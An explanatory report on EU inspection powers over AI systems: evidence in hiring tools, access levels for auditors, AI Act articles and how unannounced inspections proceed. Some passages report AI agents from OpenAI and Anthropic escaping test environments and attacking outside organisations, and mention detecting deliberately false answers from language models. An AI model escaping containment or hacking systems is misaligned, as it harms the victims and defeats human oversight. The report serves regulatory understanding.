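# Inspecting AI systems: unannounced visits, remote access, sampling and reverse-engineering by regulators

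## What is there to inspect in an AI system, and why would a regulator do so without notice?

An inspection is an official examination of a product, the records about it, or the place where people make or run it. Authorities have long inspected food, medicines and machinery. The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, brought AI systems under similar supervision. Among lawful systems, it regulates "high-risk" ones most strictly, including recruitment tools. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system (or have it developed) and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems after they reach the market. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises certain AI systems as well as general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build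 into their products.

Much of this supervision relies on documents that companies send at the authority's request, and these are often poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that many developers regard documentation as optional and that logging is often inadequate. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites research that found published audits at only 5% of the employers concerned, and 96% of those audits reported passing results. These figures do not show how many bad results went unpublished. Regulators therefore want to be able to inspect for themselves, and *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general EU law on product checks, includes a power to do so unannounced.

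### The parts of a hiring tool

One example is a tool that ranks job applicants. Applicants upload their CVs, a program called a parser turns each CV into fields such as education and years of experience, and a model gives each applicant a score. A filter then drops everyone who scores below a threshold or doesn't meet the employer's criteria, and the recruiter sees a ranked list of the rest. The provider is a software company that rents servers from a cloud company, and the deployer is the employer.

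| Part | Who usually holds it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does | The provider, on rented cloud servers, or another company whose model the provider uses | How the tool scores any given applicant |
| Source code | The provider | How the parts fit together, and any fixed rule for dropping people |
| Instructions: text telling a language model what to look for | The provider; sometimes the deployer adds its own | What the company asked the model to prefer |
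| Filters and thresholds | The provider sets defaults, the deployer its own criteria | Who never reached a human reader, and by whose choice |
| Training and test data | The provider or a data supplier | Whom the model learned from, and whom the tests covered |
| Logs | Provider and deployer; the cloud company has records of access to its servers | What happened to real applicants, and when |
| Test reports and staff messages | Mostly the provider | What the company knew, and when |

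Logs and weights together are probably the strongest evidence of how a tool affected people. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1, with a score under 0.5 meaning "do not recommend". Under the usual US standard, a group's selection rate calls for scrutiny when it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But an analysis of the same records by job found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough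 data to test.

These models always give the same score to the same input, so the researchers could also compute how applicants would have fared in jobs they never applied for. An inspector with the same material could re-run the scoring behind a disputed rejection. Tools that use language models are harder to replay because their answers may depend on the model version, the settings, a random seed and the documents the system retrieved at that moment (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*).

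Even with a power of entry, an inspector cannot recover records that were never made. Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. About 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022 showed no significant overall difference between men and women, but in mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. The cause was much harder to establish because the agency had no record of the candidates the search left out, the keywords its analysts chose or their reasons for picking one profile over another, and the vendor withheld its matching logic from both the agency and the auditor.

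A single tool may also contain parts from several vendors. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe a parser that shows no bias on its own but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. They argue that even if every company cooperates, no single one can see enough to audit the whole system. An inspector who visits one office may find that the decisive part belongs to another company.

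A provider must keep an extensive technical file. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires it to cover the main design choices, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, changes over the system's lifetime, and all test reports, dated and signed. A complete file is good evidence of what the provider intended and measured. The list does not include staff messages, which may contain the only record of an engineer writing that a test went badly and that the product would ship anyway.

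### Checks before and after sale

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the EU market. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that an independent organisation, called a notified body, assesses some systems. Article 43 of the Act leaves the assessment of recruitment tools to the provider. The market surveillance authority does not approve any of these systems in advance. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by the EU's network of product authorities, describes the general rule that companies may sell without the authority's prior approval and the authority checks afterwards. The high-risk duties begin to apply to recruitment tools on 2 December 2027, after a postponement agreed in 2026.

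Later checks matter more for software than for most goods because software keeps changing after the assessment, as parsers are updated, models retrained and thresholds adjusted. Sharma and Molamohammadi complain that the rules assume a static system. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have given a wrong picture of the other.

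### Testing from outside and looking inside

An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. White-box access lets the examiner inspect the weights, the code and the model's internal states as it produces an answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place a grey-box level in between, with access to logs, instructions and settings but not weights. An employer that uses someone else's model typically has this level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to surrounding material such as training data and the company's own test results.

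How much deeper access helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each received. One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. With reasonably large auditing networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment is a property of the model's outputs, so anyone with enough outputs can measure it.

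Another task, closer to an inspector's concerns, was to tell whether the company had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. Auditors with access to all the internal layers averaged about 0.7. These were toy models with five input features, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial product, but internal access would probably still help. It also helped auditors spot deliberately false answers from large language models, although their score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

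Where no law compels access, the company decides how much to give. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

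### From a letter to a dismantled product

Regulators usually start with whatever burdens both sides least. Suppose older applicants complain about the ranking tool. The authority requests the technical file and finds a test report showing no difference by age. It questions the staff who ran the test. Then it runs its own test, using pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. If the results contradict the report, officials may enter the provider's premises to look for the logs, the version in use and the correspondence about the test. They would take the product apart to find the cause only as a last step.

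This order follows from proportionality, the principle that an authority should go no further than its purpose requires. The AI Act makes the order binding for source code. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets where their task requires it. They get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Elsewhere, authorities follow the order more out of habit. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* sets out methods ranging from a letter to an unannounced inspection, to be chosen according to the level of risk. A serious enough suspicion can justify starting with an unannounced inspection.

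Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most perishable evidence first. In an AI system, that means the contents of the processors' memory, which the next request may overwrite, and the full text that the model received, which is lost unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last far longer. A regulator that begins with the technical file starts with durable evidence instead, and the company learns from the regulator's first letter that an investigation is under way.

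### The case for giving no warning

A company that expects inspectors can delete evidence, most obviously staff messages and unfavourable test results, since outsiders may not know they exist. Some evidence also disappears without bad intent. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone before a slow exchange of letters about them ends.

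The company can also change the system quickly. The instruction that told a language model to prefer recent graduates is a line of text, and an age filter is a setting, so an employee can alter either within minutes and restore it after the inspectors leave. Even an honest repair may destroy the evidence of how the system treated earlier applicants. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. They find no established way for an outsider to verify which version produced a given result.

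Finally, the company can show the inspectors something other than what its customers use. According to *Good Practice for Market Surveillance*, market surveillance authorities usually take samples of physical goods without telling the company beforehand, so that it cannot supply unrepresentative ones. Substitution is easy with software. A provider that knows which account belongs to the regulator can send that account's requests to a more careful version of the model, while paying customers get the ordinary one.

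### The case against surprise

An unannounced visit pulls engineers away from their work, and the only person who understands the ranking model may be on holiday. With notice, the company can have the right people and records ready. The visit also puts confidential information at risk, because inspectors could copy the weights, which are the most valuable part of the product, and the logs are full of applicants' personal data. Companies resist even voluntary audits because of the disruption and the risk to confidentiality. Goyal and colleagues concede that outsiders have extracted training data and imitated models using only API access (the connection through which other programs send inputs and receive outputs).

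Regulators can learn a good deal from audits that companies agree to. Between August 2023 and May 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited consenting providers of AI recruitment tools, reading policies and design documents and interviewing staff. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes search functions that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and tools that guessed gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. This is decent evidence that many firms will reveal and fix faults when asked. It is weaker evidence about firms with something to hide, because those firms could have declined to take part and the auditors worked largely from what the companies gave them.

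An unannounced inspection adds least where a regulator can test the public product at will. If anyone can open an account with a chatbot, officials can too, and the provider cannot easily identify them to give them special treatment. A few thousand queries from such an account may reveal more about unequal treatment than a day in the server room. Officials cannot simply sign up for a hiring tool, because providers sell it to employers under contract. A general test of the tool would not reveal one employer's filters either, so the authority needs that employer's settings and logs to examine them.

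## What inspection powers does EU law give over AI?

Authorities need legal powers to obtain evidence such as an employer's settings and logs. For AI systems, most of these powers come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general product law that also covers goods such as toys and machinery. The AI Act extends those powers to AI systems and adds a few designed for software. General-purpose AI models come under separate rules, which allow officials deep access to a model but give them no right to enter the premises of the company that made it.

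### The general list of powers

Article 14(4) of the 2019 regulation lists eleven powers that each member state must give its market surveillance authorities. Five of them matter most for inspection:

- **Documents and software (a).** The authority can require a company to provide documents, technical specifications, data and other information about a product's compliance and technical aspects. This includes access to embedded software where the authority needs it to assess compliance.
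- **Unannounced inspections (d).** Officials can carry out on-site inspections and physical checks of products without warning.
- **Entry (e).** They can enter any premises, land or vehicle that the company uses for its business, to identify breaches and obtain evidence.
- **Own-initiative investigations (f).** The authority doesn't have to wait for a complaint.
- **Samples (j).** It can acquire samples, including under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them.

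Point (a) applies wherever the company stores the information. If a hiring tool's logs sit on a cloud company's servers, perhaps in another country, the tool's provider can't refuse to supply them just because they are stored elsewhere. Officials could probably check toasters on a shop floor under point (d) alone, but they would also need point (e) to look through a software company's offices.

Article 11 of the regulation also requires authorities to weigh the likely hazards, the company's past record, complaints, and other information, including media reports, when choosing their targets. A newspaper story about a hiring tool can therefore be a reason to investigate it.

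Article 14(4) requires member states to give officials these powers rather than granting them directly, so an inspector who wants to enter an office in Milan relies on Italian law. Under Article 14(3), each state chooses whether the authority acts by itself, acts through another public body, or applies to a court for approval. Officials may therefore be able to visit on the day a complaint arrives in one state but need a judge's approval first in another.

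Italy acted fairly early. Its Law 132 of September 2025 makes the National Cybersecurity Agency responsible for supervising AI systems, including through inspections and penalties. Ireland divided the work among existing regulators, which it designated in 2025, but the government did not publish the outline of a bill to give them powers for this work until February 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

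If a provider's only EU office is in a different member state from the authority investigating it, that authority can ask its counterpart there for information it has been unable to get. The counterpart must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, but it may refuse if the request is poorly justified or would substantially impair its own work. Authorities may use each other's evidence without further formalities.

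The list may itself change, because the Commission plans a European Product Act to revise the EU's general product rules.

### How the list applies to AI systems

Article 74 of the AI Act adapts the 2019 regulation to software mainly by widening two of its terms. "Product" now includes every AI system the Act covers, whether or not it is high-risk. "Economic operator", the regulation's term for the companies it binds, now includes everyone with a role under the Act.

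The second change matters because the 2019 regulation mostly covers businesses that make, import and sell products, and generally not those that only use them. The AI Act counts deployers as operators, so an authority can inspect the employer that set an age filter as well as the provider that built the filter into the tool.

Article 74(5) allows authorities to use the powers in points (d) and (j) remotely. For example, they could examine a hiring tool through a network connection or obtain access to it under a cover identity. Article 74(5) does not include the power of entry in point (e), which makes sense because that power applies to buildings.

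Article 74 gives authorities two further kinds of access, both only for high-risk systems. The first, under Article 74(12), is full access to documentation and data sets, which the provider may have to give through an API or another remote tool. An authority could also ask for data under point (a) of the general list, but it might then have to argue that an entire training set counts as information about compliance, which is unnecessary under Article 74(12).

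The second is source code, which the authority must request with reasons and can obtain only as the last resort described earlier. An authority probably couldn't avoid the AI Act's conditions by demanding the code under the 2019 regulation, even though point (a) mentions embedded software. The 2019 regulation does not apply where a product's own legislation contains a more specific rule with the same objective, and Article 74(13) appears to be such a rule. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation states explicitly that the AI Office may not use a general power to get around the limits on a more closely regulated one.

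Neither paragraph mentions model weights. An authority seeking access to them would have to argue that they are "data or information" on the technical aspects of the product under point (a). The provider could reply that weights are at least as sensitive as source code and deserve the same protection. The text is unclear enough that both arguments seem reasonable.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises

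Under the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office, rather than national authorities, is the only supervisor of the providers of two groups of AI systems. The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

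As exceptions to the first group, national authorities remain responsible for systems related to products with their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and for systems used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

Supervision of a single hiring tool can be split between national authorities and the AI Office. If a software company builds the tool on a model licensed from an unrelated developer, the national authority supervises both the software company and the employers. If the model's developer sells the tool itself, the AI Office supervises the developer, but national authorities still supervise employers outside the developer's corporate group. Different bodies would then examine the ranking model and an employer's filter.

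National authorities can seek help from the AI Office through two procedures. An authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is slow, given that deployers may delete their logs after six months. The second procedure applies when an authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the general-purpose model inside it. The Office then enforces access to the information and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

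*Article 75a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office all the powers listed in Article 14(4) over the systems it supervises. The Office gets these powers directly from EU law rather than from each member state, although it may still need a national court's authorisation to enter premises.

The Office may open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must then notify the company. That notice would remove the surprise from a visit, but Article 75a(2) also lets the Office use its powers before it opens an investigation. It could buy a subscription under a cover identity or arrive at an office unannounced, and open the formal investigation afterwards. It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, and PPC Land describes an online tool for complaints about the systems the Office supervises.

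When the Office wants information, it can choose between two instruments:

- **A simple request.** The company is free not to answer. If it does answer, it risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information.
- **A decision.** The company must answer, and an incomplete reply can also lead to a fine. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. If it holds out, the Office can impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

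A company with something to hide may prefer to ignore a simple request, since it can lawfully stay silent but not give a false answer. The company then gains time, and the Office learns little except that it needs a decision.

Article 75a contains detailed rules on information requests and inspections but none on cover-identity purchases or reverse-engineering. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, the Office may still rely on general powers that the Act leaves unspecified. For these two techniques, the Office has only the wording of point (j) and the general duty to act proportionately and respect fundamental rights to follow.

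### General-purpose models and the missing right of entry

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the chatbot built on it. Article 74 extends the word "product" to AI systems but not to models, so the powers listed in Article 14(4) do not apply to models. Three other articles give the Commission powers over models instead, which it exercises through the AI Office.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires model providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

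*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate an AI model by testing it directly or having independent experts do so. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

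Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

None of the three articles includes a right to enter premises, with or without notice. The closest provision is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work. Access under the regulation can include the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission must first adopt a decision specifying the technical means, the conditions and a time limit, so the provider knows what officials want to see and when. An implementing regulation also can't create a right of entry that the Act doesn't contain.

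| Power | AI system under a national authority | AI system under the AI Office | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes: Article 14(4)(a) | Yes, by simple request or decision: Article 75a(3) | Yes: Article 91 |
| See training data | Full access for high-risk systems: Article 74(12) | Same | If necessary to assess compliance: Article 91 |
| See source code | High-risk systems only, as a last resort: Article 74(13) | Same | In an evaluation: Article 92 |
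| Inspect without notice and enter premises | Yes: Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Yes, at premises in the EU: Article 75a(4) | No |
| Inspect remotely | Yes: Article 74(5) | Yes: Article 75a(4) | Through access requested for an evaluation: Article 92 |
| Buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them | Yes: Article 14(4)(j) | Yes: Article 75a(1) | No express power |
| Start an investigation unprompted | Yes: Article 14(4)(f) | Yes: Article 75a(2) | Yes, subject to the conditions for each power |
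| Restrict or withdraw from the market | Yes: Article 14(4)(h) | Yes: Article 75a(1) | On the Commission's request: Article 93 |

The rules for models give officials less scope for surprise but, in one respect, deeper access. Officials evaluating a model can ask for source code without first showing that they have exhausted every test, and the implementing regulation explicitly mentions weights. This may be more useful than surprise for learning how a model behaves, because officials can run their own experiments on it. But an evaluation is a poor substitute for reading staff messages before anyone has had time to delete them when officials need to establish what the company knew and when. Officials also need skill and time to make use of deep access. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

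The AI Office may be able to gather evidence about a general-purpose model indirectly, by inspecting a chatbot built on it. A company that makes such a model usually sells a chatbot too, and the Office can inspect the company's EU premises to check the chatbot. Article 75a restricts the use of what officials collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", which is the whole AI Act, including its chapter on models. Officials could therefore probably use evidence about a model that they came across while inspecting a chatbot. The company would object that the Office had used the chatbot as a pretext, and the objection would be strong if the officials had spent the day reading only about the model. An inspection needs a stated subject and purpose, so the Office would want a real suspicion about the chatbot before trying this.

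### Duties that inspectors can enforce now

An inspection power is of little use without a legal duty for inspectors to enforce. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and the amending regulation delayed some of the most important ones.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025; enforceable by the AI Office since 2 August 2026 |
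| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety legislation | 2 August 2028 |

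The powers therefore apply before many of the duties do. If national law has given it the necessary powers, an authority could visit the provider of a hiring tool today to check for a prohibited practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews, since the Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace. The authority could not yet penalise the provider under the AI Act for lacking a technical file or for inadequate bias testing. It would also struggle to obtain source code, because it can demand the code only when it needs it to assess conformity with requirements that do not yet apply.

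Some hiring tools will not be covered even after December 2027, because under the amended Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the decisive date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. That rule is harder to apply to a hiring tool than to a lift or a ventilator, because the tool changes all the time and its provider will have a reason to describe each retrained model or new parser as a minor update. An inspector who disagrees will need to compare versions, so the version history may become some of the most valuable evidence on the premises. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

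### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry

The first big test of the new powers involves developers of general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in described earlier. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

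Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with model providers only informally before 2 August 2026 and could compel them afterwards. Informal engagement had been slow. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) calls the requests a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

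OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent its own requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted more detail on the two sets of breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

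These questions are hard to settle through written requests. The best evidence about a test environment is its configuration on the day, the logs of what the agents did, and the messages in which staff discussed the first signs of trouble. The Commission can demand all of this in writing, but it depends on the companies to find and send it. Article 92 would let officials examine the model, but an evaluation in December cannot reproduce a test environment that engineers have since repaired.

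Geography also limits the Commission. The Act applies to providers wherever they are established (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the AI Office's power of entry, where it has one, covers only premises in the EU. If the relevant servers and engineers are in the United States, officials could not visit them even if the case concerned an AI system. The Commission has to rely on fines instead. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation is punishable even if the company has broken no other rule.

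The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. The case raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Because both incidents happened during tests, some lawyers conclude that they fall outside the Commission's powers.

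Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports a different view from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A provider of one of the most capable models has a continuing duty to assess and reduce the risks it poses. If the model that escaped was already on sale, or was a close variant of one that was, the exemption for models not yet on the market seems much less likely to apply. Another argument is based on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions. However, it is doubtful that an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, since the provision seems intended for planned trials.

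Much therefore depends on facts the companies hold: which model version was running, whether customers could already use it or something like it, and what the test was for. The exemption is strongest for an unreleased prototype. The Commission may need a lot of information just to find out whether it has a case.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual turnover. They would add little to the Commission's power to gather evidence, because its implementing regulation already allows it to request information and evaluate models before proceedings begin. At that stage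 the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

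## What happens when inspectors arrive unannounced at an AI company?

In an on-site inspection, officials search the company's files themselves, rather than leaving that to the company, as the Commission did when it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, examine and copy its books and data, question its staff, and seal rooms and records. The Office has had these powers only since 27 July 2026, when the amending regulation entered into force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

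Article 75a does not explain how officials should search a company's computers. The nearest guide is the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), revised in March 2024, which covers visits to companies suspected of breaking competition law. The AI Office's officials would probably work in much the same way, because the powers are almost the same and the Office is part of the Commission. National authorities follow their own countries' procedures, which may differ.

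### The decision and the arrival

Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model and builds it into a video-interview tool for employers. A former customer tells the AI Office that the tool scores applicants on how enthusiastic they look. The Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace. The company denies that its tool recognises emotions, and the Office decides to visit.

The Office first draws up a decision ordering the inspection. It must tell the provider the subject and purpose of the investigation, the possible fines, and the right to challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. Article 75a requires this "when conducting" the inspection, so officials can probably provide the information when they arrive. Before the inspection, they must inform the market surveillance authority of the member state concerned and, in some states, obtain a court's authorisation. The Office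 may appoint outside experts to help, but Article 75a does not specify whether they may enter the premises. The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out the visit on its behalf under national law.

The wording of the subject affects what officials can look for. A subject such as "emotion recognition in the video-interview tool" would cover tests on facial expressions, but probably not the cost of training the model. In competition cases, inspectors don't have to expand on the stated subject or justify the decision to the company.

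On arrival, competition inspectors show proof of identity and written authorisations, and hand over a certified copy of the inspection decision. A manager's signature for the copy confirms only receipt. The company may call its outside lawyers, but the inspectors can enter and choose offices to work in without waiting for them. They accept only a short delay before they start reading, copying, sealing or asking questions.

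The evidence is at risk during that delay because the company now knows what the inspectors want. The European Commission's note does not list blocking user accounts among the steps inspectors postpone until the lawyers arrive, so they can presumably do that first.

### Securing accounts and live systems

As soon as the company receives the decision, it must preserve evidence and tell its staff to do the same. Inspectors can require its IT department to block individual accounts, disconnect computers from the network, and turn on "litigation hold", a function that stops mail and chat software from deleting messages.

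These steps work only if inspectors quickly reach whoever holds the administrator rights, and that person may not be in the building. Engineers in another country could change the tool while the inspectors are still in the lobby, or head office could lock the local computers remotely, as Uber has done.

The live product is harder to secure than an email account. If inspectors disconnected the servers behind the video-interview tool, employers would lose it while recruiting, and the Office would struggle to defend that as proportionate. Inspectors would do better to copy the current settings, instructions and version number at once, and ask the company to release no changes until they have finished. Article 75a(6) lets the Office order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office can also order the company to give it access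 to the system and explain it.

### Copying and searching

Competition inspectors may search cloud services, servers, laptops, phones and storage media, including employees' own devices that are used for work and are on the premises. They can use the search functions in the company's own systems or bring forensic software, which makes exact copies of the data, including recoverable deleted files, and searches those copies. According to a European Union note to the OECD, the European Commission cannot seize original documents and only copies the relevant ones.

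The company must also provide staff who can run commands, remove drives and give the inspectors administrator access. Inspectors can ask for log files that show how these employees carried out their instructions, which is a useful check when only an employee can query a database.

These methods suit competition cases, where the evidence is often an email or chat between rivals. They should work equally well on an AI company's staff messages, bug reports and test results. They are much less useful on the model itself, because its weights are numbers and a keyword search for "enthusiasm" would find nothing. Inspectors would do better to read the instructions that the tool sends to the model, or to look at what it stores about each applicant, since a column of enthusiasm scores in the logs would be strong evidence.

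Officials may come across source code during the search. The power to examine "data and other material" seems broad enough to cover it, but the last-resort condition on a high-risk system's source code would probably apply on the premises too.

The inspectors then choose what to add to the case file. They may take an email with all its attachments even if only one is relevant. The company can review the selection and object that an item is confidential legal advice, contains sensitive personal data or is unrelated to the stated subject. It receives a copy of everything added to the file. The company should warn inspectors about sensitive personal data, and they try to review those records separately. Recorded interviews would often need separate review, since applicants may talk about their health or religion.

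### Questions, seals and the search in Brussels

Inspectors may ask any employee to explain facts or documents related to the subject of the inspection, and may record the answers. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the Commission gives the company a limited time to correct or add to the answer. The Commission files the correction alongside the original answer. If an engineer explains during the inspection that the enthusiasm score comes from applicants' faces, the legal department can dispute the statement later but cannot remove it.

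When a search runs overnight, inspectors can seal rooms or records. The company must make sure nobody breaks the seals, and inspectors record the condition of each one when they remove it. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* recommends something similar for large machines, which officials may seal in place to keep them unchanged until testing is over.

Sealing an office does not protect files that staff can open from home, so inspectors need an exact copy of the data and a way to show that nobody has altered it. One standard method is to compute a hash of the copy, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the copy, its hash will no longer match the original one.

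A company may have far more messages and logs than inspectors can search in a few days. The Commission can put a copy of the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. It invites the company to be present when officials open the envelope and continue the search, and the company can claim back the extra costs. Alternatively, the company can keep the envelope somewhere safe until the inspectors return for an announced visit. Before the inspectors leave the company's premises for good, they wipe their own storage equipment.

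Article 75a doesn't mention continuing a search elsewhere. The power to take copies "in any form" may allow it, but a company worried about its trade secrets could well contest this.

### What a visit can find

Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so what they find depends on what a company keeps there. If a US developer has only sales and policy staff in Paris, inspectors who go there will not find the weights or the engineers who trained the model.

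Inspectors may still find good evidence of what the company sold. In the video-interview case, the sales team could have slides promising employers an enthusiasm score, contracts specifying it and emails from customers asking how it works. These documents would strongly support a finding of breach even if nobody in the office understood the model.

What inspectors can see may depend more on what the accounts in the building can open than on where the servers are. Competition inspectors search cloud services, and Article 75a lets officials examine data "irrespective of the medium". If a product manager in Paris can open test reports stored in Virginia, inspectors may be able to read them too, subject to the legal limits on data held abroad. A salesperson's account probably can't open them. It would therefore help the Office to know beforehand which teams work in which office.

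Officials rarely need to visit a company to access a general-purpose model's weights. In an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand as much access as the provider gives its own employees. A visit is more useful for finding internal test results, incident reports and staff messages, which a written request may miss.

Inspectors can collect less when staff work from home. In competition cases, the Commission can search managers' homes if a national court authorises it. But Article 75a covers only the company's own business premises, land and property, so inspectors cannot search an engineer's home for a phone, though the company's servers may hold the same messages.

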